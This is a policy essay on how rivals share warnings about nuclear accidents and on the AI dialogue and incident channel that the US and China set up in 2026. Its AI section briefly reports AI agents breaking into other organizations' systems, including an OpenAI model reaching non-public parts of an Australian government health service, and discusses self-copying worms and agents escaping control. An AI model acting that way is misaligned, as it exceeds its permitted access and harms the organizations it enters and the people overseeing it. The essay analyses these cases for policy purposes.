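The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear energy, adopted two conventions on September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion. Experts had drafted both in about four weeks that summer. The notification convention came into force on October 27 and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

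The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires notification when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could affect the safety of people in another country. Under Article 2, the government must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the agency. It must give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then promptly supply whatever information would help those countries protect people, such as the amount of material released and the weather.

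An accident like Kyshtym would probably not meet this test, because its fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union. The convention covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, governments "may" report other accidents but don't have to. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. A British minister told Parliament in 1996 that Britain's promise covered its military facilities and equipment, and that the government had also made classified arrangements with individual countries (Hansard, 1996).

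The second convention, on assistance, lets a country ask the IAEA or other governments for help after an accident, but does not require it to. Those asked must quickly say whether they can help, but they may refuse. The country that asks keeps control of the work on its territory.

The conventions were quick to negotiate partly because they required little. No government had to make a reactor safer, accept an inspector or pay for damage abroad. Governments had also been discussing such rules since the 1970s and had voluntary guidelines ready to turn into treaties.

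### Safer reactors

Nuclear plant operators moved faster than governments on safety itself. In May 1989, operators from both Cold War blocs met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members visit each other's plants and report their findings confidentially to the plant's managers. An operator can therefore learn about its mistakes without its government having to admit them to a rival.

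Governments then adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. Its preamble, reprinted in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), recognizes that accidents can cross borders but reaffirms that the state where the plant stands is responsible for safety. The convention covers civil nuclear power stations on land. Every three years, each government writes a report on its own plants, answers written questions from the others, and defends the report at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no inspectors or penalties.

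Peer review can embarrass a government but cannot easily make it spend money. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have committed governments to improving old reactors as well as new ones. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Countries with many old reactors had the most to pay, whichever side they had been on in the Cold War, so resistance to binding rules did not depend on rivalry.

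Ukraine kept Chernobyl's other reactors running after the accident because it needed the electricity. In December 1995 it signed a memorandum with the European Commission and the G7, a group of rich democracies. It agreed to close the plant by 2000 in return for about $2.3 billion, mostly in loans, for energy projects and safety. The last reactor shut down on December 15, 2000.

This is the upwind-downwind bargain from the acid rain game, in which countries that suffer from pollution pay the polluter to stop. It tempted Ukraine to hold out for more money. Ukraine's leaders pressed for funds to finish two newer reactors as replacements, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a loan for them a week before the closure. The parties later failed to agree on the loan's terms, and Ukraine finished both reactors mainly with other funding. Western governments also paid for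 most of a steel shelter over the destroyed reactor.

### What the Soviet collapse would have changed anyway

Moscow warned Washington about K-219 in 1986 and admitted the Kyshtym accident in 1989, so the Soviet collapse in 1991 cannot explain either disclosure. Gorbachev's policy of greater openness can explain both, as can the embarrassment of Chernobyl. He proposed an early-warning system four months before the notification convention existed, which suggests he had decided to be more open before any treaty required it.

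The deal to close Chernobyl depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union, which would probably not have let rival governments pay it to close a power station. The Soviet Union did modify its other reactors of the same design, for instance by changing the fuel and making the control rods work faster, but it had good reason to do that to protect its own people. Russia was still running seven such reactors at the end of 2025. Lithuania closed its two because the European Union made that a condition of membership, which was not a form of pressure the EU could use on Russia.

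Later Russian conduct is a better test of whether the habit of disclosure lasted. In autumn 2017, instruments across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 at levels too low to harm health there. A large group of European scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to Mayak, the site of the Kyshtym accident. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. Two years later, an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. Several Russian stations that monitor radiation for the nuclear test-ban organization then stopped sending data.

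The notification convention may not have required a report in either case, since the 2017 cloud was thin and the 2019 accident involved a weapon. Still, Moscow again shared little more than others could find out for themselves. The conventions seem to work best when an accident is too large to hide, as in 2011, when Japan's government informed the IAEA on the day of the tsunami.

### India and Pakistan

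India and Pakistan have fought several wars and both have nuclear weapons. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In December 1988 the two governments promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. To make the promise workable, they exchange lists of those sites every January 1.

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. The 35th exchange took place in January 2026, less than eight months after a four-day armed conflict in May 2025. The lists are secret, and each country reportedly left an enrichment site off its first one. They are still valuable. India would gain little by bombing a reactor if the fallout might blow back over its own territory, and Pakistan gives up little secrecy when it names a site that Indian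 satellites can already see. During the conflict, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, but India denied striking a nuclear site, and the IAEA found no sign of a radiation leak.

In February 2007 India and Pakistan signed an agreement much like the American-Soviet one of 1971. Each government must immediately tell the other about an accident with its nuclear weapons that could spread fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war, and can do so through the existing hotlines between their foreign ministries and military commanders. They extended the agreement for five years in 2012 and again in 2017, to February 2022. It is unclear from public accounts whether they had renewed it when an accident happened in March 2022.

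On March 9, 2022, India accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. It flew about 124 kilometers into Pakistan in less than four minutes and crashed near Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan announced the incident the next day. India acknowledged it only on March 11, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance, and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the military hotline to warn them. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed wrong.

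None of the agreements clearly required India to call. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and a 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc, unlike a BrahMos. The American-Soviet protocol of 1976 included a code, ATOM 444, for almost exactly this kind of accident. But India could have used the existing hotline without being required to.

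The most likely explanation for the delay is embarrassment, along with confusion inside the air force. A warning during the flight would have been nearly impossible because the missile was in Pakistani airspace too briefly for anyone to reach a senior officer. A call in the next hour would still have been useful, because Pakistan's commanders were then deciding how to respond. In May 2025, when both governments wanted to stop fighting, the same military line helped them arrange a ceasefire. It did not help after the missile launch, when using it would have required India to admit a mistake.

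### Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest, on March 4, 2022. Neither side would gain from a release of radioactive material there, since it could contaminate land that both claim. The IAEA sent a mission on September 1, and its experts have worked at the plant in rotation since. Both governments must cooperate for the experts to cross the front line.

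The operators shut down the last working reactor on September 11, 2022. This reduced the danger considerably, because some of the most harmful material decays quickly. Iodine-131, which causes thyroid cancer, has a half-life of eight days. But the fuel still needs cooling, and the pumps need electricity. From September 23 to October 23, 2025, the plant had no outside power and depended on diesel generators. The IAEA persuaded both sides to accept local truces so that crews could repair the power lines.

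The agency has had less success in getting the two sides to show restraint. In May 2023 its director, Rafael Grossi, asked both sides not to attack the plant or use it as a base for heavy weapons. Drones hit the site several times afterwards, and each side blamed the other. The IAEA's staff describe the damage but usually do not say who caused it, partly because they need both sides' permission to stay. At the end of 2025 Russia still held the plant, all six reactors were shut down, and Russian officials hoped to restart them.

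Russia and Ukraine also both want the plant's electricity, and controlling the plant strengthens either side's position in peace talks. The shared danger was enough to get the power lines repaired, because the repairs did not change who controlled the plant, but it was not enough to make Russia leave.

### Talk, information and restraint over nuclear accidents

Rival states have found it much easier to set up hotlines than to promise to use them. Alberque and colleagues list 17 hotlines between governments or alliances but only four agreements on nuclear accidents. The three agreements that Moscow signed, with the United States, France and Britain, all date from the 1970s.

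Information flows best when a message is routine, because a country that announces a planned test gives away little and has no mistake to admit. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices staffed around the clock, and in 1988 they promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that the two sides exchanged over 25,000 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Launch notices have continued through the war in Ukraine and the end of that treaty.

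States can also use the centers to share unexpected news. On September 11, 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert after the terrorist attacks and used its center to tell Moscow that this was "not directed at Russia". However, a terrorist attack is much less embarrassing to report than a faulty computer.

Even when a country willingly gives a warning, the government that receives it may not pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the officers watching the radar. The officers saw what looked like a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders discussed whether to respond. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that sending the notice through the Russian center would have prevented the scare.

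More ambitious sharing has failed. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a center in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would monitor missile launches together, using data from both countries' warning systems. It never opened, because the two sides disagreed about liability and taxes and Russia objected to American missile defenses. Even Russia and China, which are on friendly terms, don't share everything. They agreed in 2009 to notify each other of many launches, but according to Alberque and colleagues their agreement now lets each side leave out two a year.

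The India-Pakistan ban on attacking nuclear sites is the strongest case of rivals agreeing to limit themselves, and it has lasted because neither side had much use for such an attack. Reactors became safer mainly because their owners feared another accident at home or because someone else paid for the improvements. Weapons accidents have led governments to improve their own safeguards, but Washington and Moscow never agreed to let each other check those safeguards.

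## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a line for warning each other of serious incidents. Their leaders have also endorsed human control over certain military decisions. Neither government has accepted a published limit on what its AI companies may build.

| Date | Step | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
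| May 14, 2024 | Officials met in Geneva. | Talk |
| November 16, 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. | A promise of restraint |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open government talks on AI. | Talk |
| September 20, 2026 | American officials proposed mutual warnings of serious incidents. | A proposal to share information |
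| September 25–26, 2026 | Both governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. | Talk, and information once someone uses the channel |
| November 10, 2026 | Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models. | A plan to share information |
| November 19–20, 2026 | Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" after meeting Xi, and Bessent of human involvement in military decisions. | A promise of restraint, with no published text |

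### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, with support from the technology agencies. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated earlier climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a matter of national security.

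Washington also objected to China's misuse of AI, and Beijing objected to American technology restrictions, which American officials had said beforehand were not negotiable. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results modest.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first time China had publicly endorsed the principle, but the promise probably didn't change either country's plans, much like the Soviet promise to make sulphur cuts that were already planned. The United States had adopted a similar policy in 2022, and there was no public sign that China meant to hand the decision to a machine.

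The Lima wording is also narrower than American policy, which requires human involvement in the steps that inform a president's decision as well as in the decision itself. Under the Lima wording, a commander with a few minutes to respond might rely entirely on an AI system's analysis of radar data and still count as a human in control.

U.S. and Chinese officials then held no AI talks for 28 months. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved advanced systems (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

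### One dialogue, two names

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on May 19 (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*), but the leaders had signed nothing on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

On Sunday, September 20, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. Li described the talks as "not bad", but the Chinese account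 of them did not mention the proposal.

At the White House on September 24, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on the alert system, which both governments announced as Xi's visit ended.

The Chinese and American announcements nearly match. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China said the next exchange would take place in November, while the White House said it would take place by November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight items.

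The American and Chinese texts also use different names for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text refers only to AI, according to the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump clearly means AI in general, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people in almost every field, so the American text, read literally, might cover no system that exists today. A shared term would help if the two governments ever argue about whether an event was reportable.

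In his November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", The Straits Times reported. He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. China's public summary of the plan mentioned neither subject.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects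 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that China's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

The understanding about military decisions that Bessent disclosed the next day is even less clear. AsiaOne quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Some air-defense systems can already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, which the first wording would forbid and the second would probably allow.

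Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions, so the public evidence for a military understanding comes from Bessent's description. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, and by early December there was no public report of a separate round. They may count the Shenzhen meeting itself as the exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. But that meeting lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the leaders also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran,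 which would have left little time to compare methods of testing AI models.

### What the incident channel lacks

Neither government has publicly explained what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what either side must do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Older warning systems had written rules on most of these points.

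| Question | Disease outbreaks (WHO rules of 2005) | Nuclear accidents (US-Soviet agreement of 1971) | AI incidents (US-China channel of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What calls for a warning? | Two yes answers to four set questions, or one case of certain diseases | An incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, or unidentified objects on warning systems | "Incidents", with no public definition |
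| How soon? | 48 hours to assess the event and 24 more to report it | Immediately | No public deadline |
| Who receives it? | The WHO | The other government, mainly through the hotline | No named office |
| What happens next? | The country keeps sending information, such as case numbers | The country responsible tries to make the weapon harmless | No public duty |

The governments may have settled some of this in private, as Washington and Moscow did with their secret codes of 1976. But the last row would be the hardest to fill in. A country whose laboratory had lost control of an AI agent could promise to shut it down, preserve the records and tell the victim which systems the agent had entered. Each promise would give the other side the right to ask about a private company's most valuable technology.

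Choosing a threshold is also difficult. If it is too low, officials will have to report ordinary software failures and stop taking the warnings seriously. If it is as high as the "national security" standard in the American proposal, a case like the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, because the victim was a private company. The three triggers that Gomez and colleagues proposed for immediate escalation could be a starting point, though rivals would probably drop the one for theft of model weights.

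A government can warn only about what it knows, and it depends on companies to report incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. A self-copying system that doubled every 4.2 days would grow almost 12-fold in 15 days. The reports go to the state's emergency office, not to Washington. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious cyber incident on their own networks. Beijing might therefore learn of damage in China well before Washington knew that an American laboratory had caused it.

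Such a case has already involved a foreign government, though a friendly one. OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

### Whether anyone would answer, and believe it

The two countries already have hotlines, and China has sometimes declined to use them. In April 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defense ministries set up a direct line in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked for a call with his counterpart, and China refused. It had cut off several military contacts the previous August after the US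 House speaker visited Taiwan.

China has thus tended to cut off contact when it is angry, which is when a warning line matters most. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The trade officials who negotiated the AI channel may have a better chance of keeping one open than the generals did. September's meeting was their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). But the trade officials are unlikely to know much about AI agents, and the line would need staff on duty at night.

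Even if China answers a call from Washington, it may not believe what it hears. Suppose Chinese investigators find an American AI agent inside a ministry's computers and think there is a 70% chance it was an attack. Washington then calls to say it was an accident. If the United States would always call after a real accident, but would also claim an accident after half of its attacks, the investigators should raise their estimate that it was an accident from 30% to only 46%.

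A call made before the Chinese had noticed anything would be much more convincing, because an attacker who has not been caught has little reason to confess. If Washington would make such an early call after only one attack in ten, the estimate would rise to 81%. The channel's value therefore depends heavily on laboratories noticing an escape before its victims do, and in the Hugging Face case the victim noticed first.

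A private line does have an advantage over a public announcement. In the earlier example of a government deciding whether to report an outbreak, silence was the better choice if the chance of exposure was below 40%. If a confidential warning meant a loss of 1 instead of 4, that threshold would fall to 10%. This assumes that the rival keeps the warning to itself, which each government would have to take on trust.

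### Chip export controls

Training the most advanced AI models takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In October 2022 the US government began requiring a license to sell China the most powerful of these chips and much of the equipment used to make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the most important chipmaking machines, added their own restrictions.

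The rules set limits on a chip's performance, so Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that fell just below them. Washington tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia responded with a still weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 it agreed to license the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a share of the revenue. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) calls this payment a "chip tax".

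Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also apply to data centers abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Without them, a Chinese company could use chips abroad that it was not allowed to import.

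Greer kept all of this out of the September talks, although the controls are what China has most consistently wanted to discuss. Some experts think that was a mistake. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* reports that Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. This would be a side payment like those that helped downwind countries in the acid rain game. But it would give China computing power, which adds directly to a rival's strength, so a US government worried about relative gains would find it about the hardest concession to make.

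In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a modest exchange of technical practices on cybersecurity threats, AI help with weapons, and unreliable AI systems. The two countries would not negotiate over export controls, open-source policy or China's access to American models.

Events since September support part of their case, because the leaders met and discussed AI three days after the new curbs. But the agreements the two governments have made so far require little of either side. A promise to hold back a powerful model would require a real sacrifice from Chinese companies, and Beijing would have good reason to ask for something in return. The evidence so far doesn't show whether Beijing would agree to such a limit without relief on chips.

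### Did a common danger bring them together?

American officials have come close to citing the common danger as their reason. Before the September talks, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the American side planned to raise AI-enabled cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information.

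The joint outcomes do not mention cyberattacks, pathogens or escaped AI agents. The closest thing to an official link to these harms is a newspaper's account of the American agenda and Bessent's general remarks about shared risks and misunderstandings.

In mid-May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue, about two months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Those incidents therefore cannot explain the dialogue, but they could help explain the incident channel that Bessent proposed in September. By then, prominent people in technology and politics had also been calling for stricter AI regulation for weeks.

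The danger cannot explain why the talks stopped for 28 months, either. AI systems became much more capable in that time, so if growing danger were enough to bring rivals together, the governments should have met more often. Instead, they talked about AI when relations were improving. The two countries fought a trade war in 2025 and resumed the dialogue during a truce.

Trump and Xi also planned four meetings in 2026, and each one created pressure to announce something. George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that both sides may want to pick relatively easy issues to show results. He was talking about farm trade and counted AI among the hard issues, but within AI, a dialogue and a telephone line are relatively easy to agree on.

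Beijing had other reasons too. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) interprets Xi's approach in May as an attempt to prolong the trade truce, gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. The two governments have since extended the truce to January 10, 2027. The first official AI talks since Geneva took place within the trade negotiations, which suggests that the talks partly served the trade relationship. Acid rain served a similar diplomatic purpose in the 1970s, when Moscow wanted to hold a conference before it had chosen a topic.

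The trade truce and the summit calendar most likely determined when the governments talked, while fear of AI helped determine what they talked about. Washington proposed warnings about serious incidents, which make sense only if someone expects such incidents. If it had wanted only a friendly headline, it could have announced joint research or student exchanges.

Before the May summit, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge facing both countries, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

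### What the two sides could safely exchange

Bucknall and colleagues offer the most systematic guide to what the dialogue could cover. They compared the risks of working with a rival in four areas of technical safety research: methods for verifying claims about AI, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and evaluations, which test what a model can do or is likely to do.

Cooperating on verification and protocols, the two areas they favored, would reveal little sensitive information. A protocol might explain how to disconnect a test machine from the internet, for example, and a Chinese laboratory could adopt it without learning anything about an American model. Verification researchers look for ways to check a company's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, without seeing the model. Rivals can develop these methods together and each examine them for hidden weaknesses.

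Evaluations are riskier to share, and Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models could involve both safer and riskier exchanges. The two governments could compare how many times to repeat a test or how to stop a model from finding the answers online. Comparing their test questions about biological weapons would reveal far more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details.

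At the 13th round of an unofficial dialogue, American and Chinese experts worked through scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*. Xiao works at the center, which is at Tsinghua University. Officials will need shared definitions before they can agree on what an incident is, and unofficial meetings have already done some of that work.

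Scientists have agreed on more than governments have. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, signed a statement proposing "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Others covered weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, seeking power and a system deceiving its own developers. Some of the same scientists called for limits again at later meetings, including one in Shanghai in July 2025.

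These statements are good evidence that experts in both countries fear similar things, but weak evidence of what governments will do, because the signatories do not control laboratories or armies. The line on self-copying is already under strain, since Guan and colleagues have built a worm that used an open-weight model to copy itself across a test network.

The United States and China may need more time to find the right officials than to choose the right subjects. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each side needs institutions that can define risk thresholds, test models and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It estimates that the process will take at least one to two years. MacCarthy and Schonander make a similar point about Geneva and recommend delegations that combine senior officials with technical experts.

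### The case for low expectations

Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that might stifle AI. An administration with these views could easily accept a warning line but would probably reject any limit that slowed American companies as much as Chinese ones.

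The two aims can conflict. In the interview in which he described the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, American safety depends more on staying ahead than on Chinese restraint, and every American advance gives China the same reason to speed up its own work.

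Chinese officials and state media have their own reasons for suspicion. In *AI for good* (2026), published in June, People's Daily Online accused some American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately obstructing cooperation. The September dispute over distillation added to the resentment. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, has criticized an Anthropic policy memo for assuming that safety talks could survive "sharper competitive denial". He thinks publicly describing China's progress as the product of loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks harder.

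The talks have gone ahead so far despite new disputes. The September advisory on distillation came out 12 days before the Manhattan talks, and the November chip rules came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the new working groups as an effort to make the two countries' stability "more durable and institutionalized". A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test, since such crises have cut off military contacts before.

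Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could settle several open questions about the channel without giving up anything of value, by naming the offices that will run it, agreeing on a short list of events to report, and sending a test message.
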